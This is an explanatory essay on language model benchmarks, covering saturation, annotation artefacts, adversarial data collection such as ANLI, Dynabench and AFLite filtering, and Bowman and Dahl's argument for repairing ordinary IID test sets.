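# Whether adversarial and out-of-distribution test sets fix what is wrong with language model benchmarks

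## How language benchmarks are built and why they stop working

Researchers track the progress of language models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of examples and a rule for scoring a model's answers. It stands in for a task, the abstract skill that the researchers care about. For instance, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage is a task, and Cosmos, a set of such questions about English personal narratives, is a benchmark for it. A benchmark is valid to the degree that it measures its task faithfully, so that a better score means greater ability. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, draw this distinction between tasks and benchmarks and add that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark is valid.

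Around 2019 and 2020, language models reached or passed human scores on several prominent benchmarks while still failing cases that most readers would find easy. Some researchers responded with adversarial selection, which builds a test set from examples that a chosen "target model" gets wrong. In adversarial collection, people write new examples to try to make the target model err. In adversarial filtering, a program removes the examples that the target model handles easily from an existing pool. Bowman and Dahl replied that adversarial selection hides the faults of benchmarks without repairing them. Samuel Bowman had himself helped build the four benchmarks described below.

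### The standard recipe

Much of the argument concerns natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral").

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) set the pattern for collecting such examples at scale with the Stanford corpus SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a caption that must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true (neutral), and "The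 pets are sitting on a couch" as one that must be false, since dogs cannot run and sit at once (contradiction).

For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the official one. Bowman and colleagues then divided the corpus into roughly 550,000 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs for tuning and 10,000 test pairs, with no caption appearing in more than one part. Developers fit a model to the training pairs, and its accuracy, the share of test pairs it labels correctly, determines its rank.

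A test set of this kind is IID, short for "independent and identically distributed", meaning that its examples come from the same source and procedure as the training data. An out-of-distribution test set comes from a different source or procedure. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has both kinds. Its premises come from ten genres of American English. The test set has 2,000 randomly selected pairs from each genre, but the training set covers only five genres. A test pair with a premise from a travel guide is IID because travel guides are among those five, while one from a face-to-face conversation is out-of-distribution because the training set has no face-to-face conversations.

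Out-of-distribution test sets are not always difficult. ESIM, then one of the strongest NLI models, scored 72.3% on genres in its training data and 72.1% on genres that were not. A bigger change of data did lower its accuracy, from 86.7% on SNLI's test set after training on SNLI to 60.7% on the same test set after training on MultiNLI. Neither comparison is adversarial, because nobody chose the test pairs to defeat a model.

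### How GLUE and SuperGLUE filled up

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. The best-known case is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which combined nine existing English datasets, including MultiNLI, into a single competition. Teams uploaded their models' answers to a website, and a leaderboard ranked the models by their average score over the nine tasks.

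The average GLUE score was 70.0 at launch and had reached 83.9 by 24 May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance in *Human vs. Muppet* to see how much room for improvement remained. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and twenty practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on each test example, which produced a human score of 87.1. By early July, the best model had scored 88.4. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a platform for adversarial data collection, notes that GLUE's creators had described it as beyond the reach of 2018 methods.

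Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues were already building a replacement, described in *SuperGLUE* (2019). They asked the research community for proposals, received about thirty, and tried the suitable ones on both people and BERT, a Google model whose variants then dominated the GLUE leaderboard. They kept eight tasks that people could do and BERT could not yet do well. Their best BERT system averaged 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people. This was a mild form of adversarial selection, which chooses tests by what a current model gets wrong, but it was applied to whole tasks instead of single examples. The human score stood for about twenty months. Microsoft's model *DeBERTa* (2020) scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 a week later. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that a Google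 system had also passed the human score. Bowman told VentureBeat there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that models had passed the human score on SuperGLUE on average but not on every task. The combined DeBERTa system beat people on three of the eight tasks. On one of them, a reading-comprehension set called MultiRC, it led by about nine points, which added 1.1 points to its eight-task average, but its overall lead was only 0.5. If it had tied with people on MultiRC, it would have finished below them overall, and the human score for MultiRC came from only part of the test set. Other human scores also rest on little data: *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes estimates based on 100 test examples and the majority vote of five workers. SuperGLUE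 had stopped being a useful measure either way, because the leading models' scores had bunched together near the top, whether or not any had beaten people.

Saturation remains common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks and checked whether the top five models' scores on each differed by more than the expected noise. They found high or very high evidence of saturation on 29 of them. They also note, as complaints about GLUE tend not to, that a benchmark may be saturated because models have mastered it. Saturation alone doesn't show whether models have mastered the task or only the test set.

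### Failures at the top of the leaderboard

Some of the evidence that models had not mastered language came from GLUE and SuperGLUE themselves. GLUE included a small diagnostic set of natural language inference (NLI) pairs, which experts built around particular features of language such as negation and quantifiers. In July 2019, when the leading model already scored above the human average on the main tasks, the best model score on the diagnostic set was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for humans, on a correlation scale where uninformed guessing scores 0. Bowman gave an example of this kind of pair in a talk titled *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?* "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends". By the time of the talk, T5, a later Google model, had narrowed the gap but still trailed people by ten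 points.

Other researchers wrote simple tests. In McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 0% on one group of sentence pairs. For example, it classified "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge". In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues borrowed the idea of systematic test cases from software engineering and found critical failures in both commercial systems and research models. In one of their trials, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment-analysis model used the method to find new bugs, even though it had already tested the model extensively.

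Test cases like these show that a model can score well and still lack a skill. They are poor evidence of how much skill the model lacks overall, because their writers chose the constructions in advance. Wang and colleagues made the same point about the GLUE diagnostics, which they offered as a tool for analysing errors, not as a benchmark. It was still unclear how a model could do so well on thousands of ordinary test examples without the skill those examples were supposed to require.

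### Annotation artefacts

Part of the explanation is how the examples were written. An annotation artefact is a pattern left by the writing process that lets a model find the right answer without the intended skill. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced such patterns in SNLI and MultiNLI to the habits of crowdworkers who had to write three sentences per premise and wanted to finish quickly.

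To write something that must be true, workers made the premise vaguer by changing a dog to an animal, a guitar to an instrument, or an exact number to "some" or "at least". For something that might be true, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective that the premise did not mention. For something false, they used "no", "nobody" or "never", or said the people in the picture were asleep. Cats turn up often in SNLI's contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from the official example, which includes "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick". Length also helps predict the label, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailments.

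To find out how well these patterns predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. A model that receives only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so if the data had no artefacts, fastText should have done about as well as a program that always gives the most common label. They then scored DIIN, a strong NLI model that receives both sentences, separately on the test pairs that fastText had got right and those it had got wrong.

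| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI, familiar genres | MultiNLI, unfamiliar genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| DIIN, all test pairs | 86.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| DIIN, pairs fastText got right | 93.4 | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| DIIN, pairs fastText got wrong | 72.7 | 64.1 | 64.4 |

Guessing would get a third of the answers right, so the 67% overstates the share of SNLI that artefacts give away. After allowing for guessing, that share is roughly half for SNLI and a little under three tenths for MultiNLI, which is still a lot. DIIN's scores fall by more than twenty points when the cues point to the wrong answer, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its success at NLI. The same scores show that DIIN was doing more than following cues, because a model that relied only on them would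 score close to zero on the pairs that fastText got wrong.

A test set can be out-of-distribution in its subject matter and still share the training set's worst fault, its artefacts. The last column shows that fastText loses less than two points when the genre changes. The premises in the unfamiliar genres come from new sources, but crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in response to much the same instructions, so the hypotheses contain the same artefacts.

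The problem extended beyond two datasets. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same check to ten NLI datasets, and in six of them the hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label. Experts can avoid the problem on a small scale. They made GLUE's diagnostic pairs by editing real sentences as little as possible, and hypothesis-only classifiers scored near chance on them. Cheaper alternatives have been harder to find. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) tried two methods in which a program proposed the sentence pairs and people only labelled them. Models trained on these pairs generalised no better than models trained on pairs written by crowdworkers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still used hypothesis-only models to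 check NLI data.

### Other causes of failure

Artefacts are the best-documented problem with benchmarks, but there are at least four others: missing coverage, wrong or disputed labels, too few examples, and scoring that rewards socially biased models. Bowman and Dahl's four criteria for a good benchmark address the same problems. Fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, ten times as many SNLI pairs, written to the same instructions, would contain the same artefacts.

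A benchmark lacks coverage when it has few or no examples of something the task requires. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so they describe concrete scenes. Williams and colleagues observed that words about time, belief or obligation ("yesterday", "know", "should") are too rare in SNLI to affect scores. Gaps also let models rely on shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MultiNLI's training set that fit the rule "if every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, answer entailment" and only 261 that break it.

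Some labels are careless mistakes, but others concern questions on which sensible people differ. To show that some questions have no single right answer, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". All five labels agreed on just 58.3% of the SNLI pairs that workers rechecked. Disputed labels can also raise models' scores relative to people's, because models learn from the training set how annotators usually answer, while people give their own judgment. Nangia and Bowman saw something like this on a GLUE task about duplicate questions from the website Quora. BERT, with 364,000 training examples, beat their workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures, and Nangia and Bowman struggled to write concise instructions that matched the official labels. When they kept only the test examples on which all five workers agreed, the average human lead over BERT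 across GLUE grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

Small test sets make real differences between models hard to detect. One SuperGLUE task, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, has 146 test examples, so a single answer moves the score by 0.7 points. Another task has 250, so a score of 90% has a margin of nearly four points on either side from sampling error alone. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that, for several GLUE tasks, most attempted comparisons with the best existing model had too little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) to be trusted.

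The last cause is that benchmarks can reward prejudice. Text from crowdworkers and the web contains stereotypes, and a model that learns them can gain points by guessing in line with them. Bowman and Dahl accept that a system may understand language well and still be prejudiced, but they want benchmarks to rank an unprejudiced model above a prejudiced one that is otherwise equal. SuperGLUE includes a separate check for gender bias, with pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. According to Bowman's talk, T5 was ten times as likely as people to act on irrelevant gender information on this check, but the result did not count towards its place on the leaderboard.

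## The case for adversarial test sets

The researchers who turned to adversarial selection were reacting to saturated leaderboards, failures on simple cases and artefacts, and they blamed much of this on how people write examples. If a current model is used during collection, writers get no credit for an example that gives away its own answer, because the model already gets it right, so they have to write something else.

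Researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina applied this idea by paying people to write examples that would fool a model. A group at the Allen Institute for AI wrote a program that filters examples after people have written them. Facebook later built Dynabench, a public platform for adversarial collection, and its founders gave the fullest account of why other researchers should adopt it.

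### Writing examples to fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) wanted an NLI benchmark that would stay difficult for longer than GLUE had. They collected ANLI in three rounds, each against a stronger target model.

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk received a "context", which is a premise several sentences long, and a target label (entailment, contradiction or neutral).
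2. The worker wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but might mislead the model.
3. The target model classified the pair, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label.
4. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again with the same context and label, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in the later ones. If the model chose another label, the worker explained why it might have gone wrong.
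5. Two other workers checked each apparent error, and a third broke any tie. The pair counted as a verified model error if two checkers supported the writer's label. If two checkers agreed on a different label, that label replaced the writer's and the pair could serve only for training. If nobody agreed, Nie and colleagues threw the pair away.
6. At the end of the round, they set aside a development set and a test set, trained a new target model on the remaining examples along with older data, and started again with new contexts.

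In one example from the third round, the context was a news report about a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost. The worker wrote "The Lamppost was stationary", which the report entails, but the model predicted "neutral". The worker explained that lampposts don't typically move.

The first target model was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and the first contexts were short Wikipedia passages. For the later rounds, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT trained on more text. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round added contexts from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. Pay rose as the rounds got harder, and writers earned a bonus for every error the checkers confirmed.

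| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent model errors (% of hypotheses) | 29.68 | 16.59 | 17.47 | 14.79 |
| Verified model errors (% of hypotheses) | 18.33 | 8.07 | 8.60 | 6.92 |
| Tries per verified error, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per verified error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

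Checking ruled out more than a third of the apparent errors in the first round and about half in the later rounds. The rate of confirmed errors fell by more than half between the first two rounds, and writers needed nearly twice as many tries to find one. The small rise in the third round comes from the new kinds of text, since the rate on Wikipedia contexts kept falling. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were improving. We can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from training on ANLI, because the biggest drop coincided with the switch from BERT to RoBERTa.

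The test sets contain only verified model errors, with 1,000 pairs from each of the first two rounds and 1,200 from the third. The three labels appear in equal numbers. Some of the pairs come from workers whose writing appears nowhere in the training data, so a model can't do better on those pairs by learning a writer's style. The training data also includes hypotheses that the model got right, which nobody checked.

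To study how writers fooled the models, Nie and colleagues had an expert classify 500 development examples from each round by the kind of reasoning they required. Reasoning about numbers and quantities was involved in 38% of the examples in the first round, 32% in the second and 10% in the third. Retraining may have repaired this weakness and led writers to exploit others. But numbers also appeared in fewer of the contexts, falling from over 70% in the first two rounds to 42% in the third, so writers had less material for numerical examples.

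Nie and colleagues meant the examples for training as well as testing, and they present them as more useful than the same amount of ordinary data. When they replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MultiNLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI data, the model's accuracy on ANLI rose steeply, while its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by half a point or less.

### Filtering out the easy examples

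Adversarial collection relies on people to notice a model's weaknesses. The group at the Allen Institute doubted that people could notice all the patterns in their own writing. They started from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles that experts wrote so that word associations would not help. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. By 2019, models were scoring around 90% on variants of the challenge, and other researchers had found word associations in 13.5% of the puzzles.

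For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write about 77,000 Winograd-style questions. Other workers checked them, and 53,000 passed. The researchers then filtered those with AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering".

They first trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, which they did not use again. With this model they converted each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question inside the model. Next they drew 10,000 questions at random and trained a linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is, to predict the right answer from the embedding. They recorded its predictions on all the questions it had not trained on. They repeated this with 64 random draws and gave every question a predictability score:

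score = correct predictions of the question's answer ÷ all predictions of its answer

AFLite scored each question by the fraction of classifiers that answered it correctly, counting only those that had not trained on it. At the start, that was about 50 of the 64, so a question reached the threshold of 0.75 if roughly 38 of the 50 got it right. AFLite removed the 500 highest-scoring questions at or above the threshold, trained 64 new classifiers on samples of the rest, and scored everything again. It stopped when fewer than 500 questions reached the threshold, after more than sixty passes, with 12,282 questions remaining. Because each classifier still trained on 10,000 questions, each score by then depended on only about a dozen classifiers, so the last removals were less reliable than the first.

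The steps are repeated because each removal changes what a classifier can learn from the remaining questions. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) supplied the theory in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They define a dataset's bias, relative to a given embedding, as the average accuracy of such classifiers on questions held out from training. Ideally, a program would search all subsets above a minimum size and keep the one with the lowest bias, but there are far too many to try. Since the bias equals the average of the predictability scores, removing the highest-scoring questions and recalculating is a workable shortcut.

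According to Sakaguchi and colleagues, AFLite removes patterns that people and word counts miss. One question it removed is about a monkey who loved playing with some balls but ignored some blocks "because he found them exciting", where "them" means the balls. No single word gives the answer away, but "exciting" is a positive word, the monkey loved the balls, and many other questions in the set also matched a positive word with the thing someone liked. Le Bras and colleagues go further and say that AFLite can remove biases that nobody has identified. Most other methods need a researcher to identify the pattern first, as with the hypothesis-only cues in SNLI.

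They tested this on artificial data, where they knew which patterns were spurious. Points of two colours lay in concentric rings, which no straight line can separate, and they gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed their colour. A linear classifier could then separate the colours by using those features. After they ran AFLite, the linear classifier could no longer separate the colours, but a more flexible classifier could still separate them using the rings.

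On real data, the best support comes from a test set that AFLite did not filter. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 182,000 SNLI pairs left after moderate filtering, then tested it on the misleading sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues wrote. It scored 94%, 46% and 39% on the three types of pair, while a model trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs scored 88%, 28% and 22%. A model trained on a random sample of 182,000 pairs did worse than either. The model trained on the full set had evidently learned a shortcut from many of the removed examples. On GLUE's diagnostic pairs, however, training on the filtered data changed the results by less than three points in either direction.

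This evidence is about training, and it is harder to tell whether the filtered examples make a good test. Le Bras and colleagues offer the filtered version of SNLI as an upgraded benchmark. With a stricter filter, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Cutting the training data to the same size at random lowered accuracy only to 88.3%, so having less data explains little of the drop. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove examples that are simply easy. AFLite can't distinguish these from examples with spurious patterns, because its classifiers work from RoBERTa's embeddings. If RoBERTa has properly worked out an answer, its embedding may reveal that answer just as a spurious pattern would.

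WinoGrande suggests that AFLite removes more than spurious patterns. After training on 40,938 questions, about three quarters of which AFLite had rejected, RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for people. When it trained only on the 9,248 questions that AFLite had kept, it did no better than chance. Training on about 10,000 questions drawn at random from the larger set brought it to 74.7%, so the amount of data was not the problem. The rejected questions therefore taught RoBERTa something that helped with the questions AFLite had kept. That may have been real skill or a pattern that survived the filter, but neither fits the idea that AFLite had separated the bias from the task.

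### Dynabench and the moving target

Facebook launched Dynabench in September 2020. It runs in a web browser and follows much the same procedure as ANLI. It began with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. When new models handle most of the examples that the old ones got wrong, the organisers can start another round with the new models.

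Supporters of adversarial test sets argue that fixed tests overstate what models can do. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) compares a fixed benchmark to an exam that a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions. For example, someone testing a model might write a glowing restaurant review saying that the tacos are "to die for" and that it "stinks" that they can't return soon. A model that associates those words with complaints will call the review negative. Meta AI proposes judging a system by how often it makes mistakes when it interacts with people.

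Kiela and colleagues also argue that worst-case performance is much more interesting than the average, which is what ordinary test sets measure. A system has to handle the worst case if people depend on it in a critical setting. A high average is not very reassuring if the remaining errors are serious or if someone can trigger them at will. The argument is convincing for hate speech detection, since people who want to post abuse do look for wording that gets past a filter. It is less convincing for a tool whose users all want it to succeed. Also, adversarial collection finds the errors that paid writers come across in a handful of tries, which are not strictly the worst case.

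The founders also expect adversarial collection to remove artefacts. In some datasets of questions about images, "2" is often the right answer to "how many", so a model can score well without using the image. On Dynabench, writers who noticed this would ask about images showing three of something and fool the model every time. Once developers had trained on those examples, the trick would stop working and writers would look for another weakness. Kiela and colleagues conclude that "any model biases will be fixed in the limit". This depends on writers noticing the bias and developers retraining the model.

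The hate speech project is an encouraging case. Trained analysts rather than crowdworkers wrote the examples over four rounds. Developers retrained the model after each round, and its error rate fell from one round to the next. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a set of diagnostic tests that other researchers had written separately, and beat the models tested in the HateCheck paper. The improvement therefore extended beyond the analysts' own examples.

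*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) examines mathematically whether such rounds keep helping. In its model, developers in each round produce a classifier with an error rate of about ε on the current data. People then find its errors, and the next round's data mixes those errors with the earlier data. If the first round's data resembles the cases of interest, a majority vote of the first three classifiers has an error rate on the order of ε². If ε is 5%, that is 0.25% times some constant, a big improvement.

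Improvement is guaranteed only for the first three rounds. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error never falls below the order of ε², however many rounds follow, because a classifier that learns the newest errors can forget examples that earlier ones got right. Their simulations on two popular datasets also stalled after a few rounds. The proof concerns worst cases, so it doesn't mean that every project will stall. But even under its generous assumption that people find every kind of error a classifier makes, repeating the rounds doesn't guarantee that all biases disappear. A more complicated design, which runs several sequences of rounds and combines their models, can bring the error down to the order of ε³.

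Meta AI (2020) made the boldest claim when Facebook released ANLI, calling its approach "impossible to saturate", and the Dynabench announcement made a similar promise. Nie and colleagues wrote more modestly that if ANLI saturates, someone can collect a new round. The promise applies to this process of adding rounds, but any single test set is as fixed as SNLI once its makers release it. AFLite filtered WinoGrande once, and no further rounds followed, although Sakaguchi and colleagues, who built it, had called for datasets that evolve along with the models. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande despite little progress in commonsense reasoning. Developers kept using it to test later models, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4.

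### The founders' answers to objections

Kiela and colleagues listed objections to their own approach and admitted they could not answer all of them. They agreed that people trying to fool a model may write unnatural sentences. On the sentiment task, they found that asking workers to edit a real review produced more varied language than asking them to invent one. They also recommended mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably text that people had written for their own purposes, so that an evaluation covers both the average and the worst case. An earlier reading-comprehension project, *Beat the AI*, had already shown that training on adversarial questions alone made models worse at ordinary ones. Their recommendation to mix the two is sensible, but it means even Dynabench's founders did not want adversarial examples to replace ordinary test sets entirely.

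One objection is that writers might concentrate on one weakness of the target model while new models lose abilities that earlier rounds tested. To prevent this, Kiela and colleagues would score models on every past round and on any good fixed test set, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They compare this to software testing, where developers keep old tests when they add new ones. Another objection is that the examples might depend too heavily on one model, in which case they would target an ensemble of models with different designs. Dynabench's fourth round of NLI data already used two designs.

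They concede that no one can include models that don't exist yet. They hope that a varied ensemble of good models will make roughly the mistakes that future models find difficult to avoid, though they say there is no guarantee. An ensemble spreads the selection over more models, but a new model unlike any of them will still face a test made from other models' errors.

A changing benchmark also makes scores harder to compare over time. Kiela and colleagues reply that machine translation researchers have long accepted this, since their competition uses a new test set each year and nobody treats a score from 2014 as comparable with one from 2016. This answers the complaint about change but doesn't address selection, because a new translation test need not consist of sentences that one of the competitors got wrong.

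Dynabench also raised two practical objections. It suited tasks with a clear right answer, and Kiela and colleagues did not settle how to decide whether a model had failed at a task such as summarising, where many answers are acceptable. It was also expensive. A checked example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and nearly $1.00 for ANLI, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool. They argued that the extra expense would be worthwhile if adversarial test sets lasted longer.

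### What became of Dynabench

Dynabench grew quickly and became less adversarial. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) described a system that let outside researchers set up a task with a short configuration file, which had previously taken months of programming. By then Dynabench had collected 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowdworkers, across 24 tasks and 38 rounds.

Dynabench no longer required a model in the loop. A translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used it to receive and score models, without collecting any data on it. Another project used it to compare training sets for labelling images. Teams still collected adversarial examples for hate speech, questions about images and several versions of NLI. But much of the platform's appeal was that it could host and score models for any kind of benchmark.

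Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its MLPerf tests of computer hardware. MLCommons planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a competition that evaluates datasets and methods for improving them. The page of MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* working group, which is responsible for Dynabench, still lists the main scientific question as whether collecting data with people and models in the loop leads to faster progress. The group's goals include finding a sustainable source of funding. Unlike a fixed benchmark, which needs little money once it exists, a benchmark that keeps changing needs funding for every round.

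### Fooling rate and fooling set

Adversarial collection produces two measurements, and people who argue for it often confuse them. One is the fooling rate, the share of attempts in which people get a model to make a verified error. The other is a model's score on the fooling set, the examples that fooled the target model. Meta AI's statement that "The harder the model is to fool, the better it is" is about the fooling rate. But ANLI's test sets, which other researchers can download to rank their own models, are fooling sets.

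In the first round of ANLI, writers fooled BERT with 18% of their hypotheses. BERT scored 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only pairs that BERT got wrong. It would have scored 0% whether writers had fooled it half the time or once in a thousand attempts. Across all three rounds, writers produced about 169,000 examples, but the test sets contain only 3,200 of them, so someone who has only the test sets can't tell how hard those examples were to find.

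Another model's score on the fooling set measures how many of the target's errors it avoids, but not how many different errors it makes, because nobody searched for those. To measure its fooling rate, people have to try to fool that model, just as in an oral exam the examiner bases each student's questions on that student's own answers.

Nie and colleagues proposed the fooling rate as a measure of model quality, but only if the writers' ability and the difficulty of the contexts stay the same. Both are hard to keep constant, and the rate's increase in ANLI's third round shows how a change of contexts can hide an improvement. Published rates may also be calculated differently. Nie and colleagues report a verified error rate of 9.52% for ANLI as a whole, while Kiela and colleagues report 33.24% for Dynabench's NLI task, which includes ANLI and only about 1,000 further examples. Even if all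 the added examples had fooled a model, the overall rate would have stayed near 10%, so the two figures must measure different things.

Under controlled conditions, the fooling rate does change when the model changes. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment with 20 rounds of 550 hypotheses each. One group targeted a model that never changed, and another targeted a model that the researchers kept updating with new data. They collected both groups at the same time of day to keep the writing quality comparable. The fooling rate stayed roughly level against the unchanged model and fell against the updated one.

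Bowman and Dahl reject test sets built from a target model's errors but accept this kind of comparison. They suggest supplementing frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark with occasional adversarial competitions, in which organisers measure how hard it is to find valid examples that defeat each system. Such a competition would need new examples written for every system it compared, so a developer could not run it after each small change to a model. Developers can rerun a downloaded fooling set without writing new examples, and most researchers who have used ANLI have used it that way.

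## The case for repairing ordinary test sets

Bowman and Dahl share most of the complaints that led to Dynabench but disagree with its remedy. They argue that researchers can correct each fault directly and keep using fixed IID test sets, and that a test set made from a target model's errors lowers scores without correcting the faults. Their 2021 position paper contains no experiments. Some of its claims follow from logic alone, but others still lacked evidence when it was published.

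### What a benchmark is for

Their scientific goal is to build machines that understand everyday text comprehensively and reliably within a particular task, language variety and subject area. For Cosmos, the task is answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, the variety is roughly American English, and the subject area is personal stories. Once researchers have settled all three, they can ask whether a set of examples represents them. Much of the argument against adversarial selection is that it chooses examples by one model's errors, which don't define a subject area or a variety of English.

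Without a trusted benchmark, newcomers to the field have no accepted way to show that a new method works, and specialists can pick whichever test flatters theirs. To restore that trust, Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria:

- **Validity:** a good score should imply robust performance on the task within its subject area.
- **Reliable annotation:** the labels should be correct, and the scoring should allow for examples on which reasonable people disagree.
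- **Statistical power:** the test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between models that matters.
- **Social bias:** the test should reveal harmful biases and should not reward developers for building biased models.

They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

### Different without being better

Their central claim is that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark".

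Collecting examples that a model gets wrong is not sufficient to make a good test set. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a collection of its own mistakes, however good it is, as BERT did on ANLI's first round. The examples may still have wrong labels, cover only a small part of the task, or contain artefacts that the target model happened not to learn.

A benchmark doesn't need examples chosen for their difficulty, because it only has to separate better models from worse ones, and it can do that even when all of them get most examples right. A big enough test with accurate labels can distinguish a model that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 98.1% of the time. Such a test would be expensive, as Bowman and Dahl admit.

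They also argue that adversarial selection gives developers a bad incentive. Suppose a task has 1,000 questions and the target model gets 100 of them wrong. Those 100 become the test set. Model A gets only 50 of the 1,000 wrong, all of them in the test set. Model B gets 100 wrong, none of them in the test set. Model B therefore scores 100% on the test set and Model A scores 50%, although Model A makes half as many errors on the full task.

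| | Correct on all 1,000 questions | Correct on the 100-question test set |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 90% | 0% |
| Model A | 95% | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 100% |

Model B tops the leaderboard even though it is no better than the target, because nobody looked for its errors to include in the test. Bowman and Dahl write that a developer can succeed with a model that is "different without being better". A developer could try this by avoiding all the text used in the target's pretraining (the first, general stage of training), so that the new model develops different quirks. They expect this incentive to slow progress and produce spurious claims of discovery.

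The arithmetic is sound, but the example is extreme. If models share most of their errors, a model that is better overall will usually do better on the items the target model gets wrong, and the ranking will be roughly right. In 2021 Bowman and Dahl had no measurements of how often the ranking goes wrong and no case of a developer who had exploited the loophole. Later that year, Phang, Chen and colleagues found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) that rankings on filtered test sets could depend heavily on the choice of target model.

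### Skills that drop out of the test

Bowman and Dahl set three minimum conditions for validity. A test should reflect the full range of words and constructions that people use in the chosen setting. It should plausibly test every skill the task needs. And it should be free enough of artefacts that a model can't get near human scores without those skills. A clear gain on a fully valid test would also show up on any other reasonable test of the same task.

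They find no easy source of such examples. Crowdworkers given simple instructions write many repetitive, easy ones. Text that people wrote for their own purposes avoids this, but sentence pairs for NLI do not occur naturally, and the questions people ask a product depend on what they think it can answer. Experts can write careful examples, but they tend to focus on features of language that researchers already study. Using experts also gives the research community direct control over the data used to evaluate its own systems.

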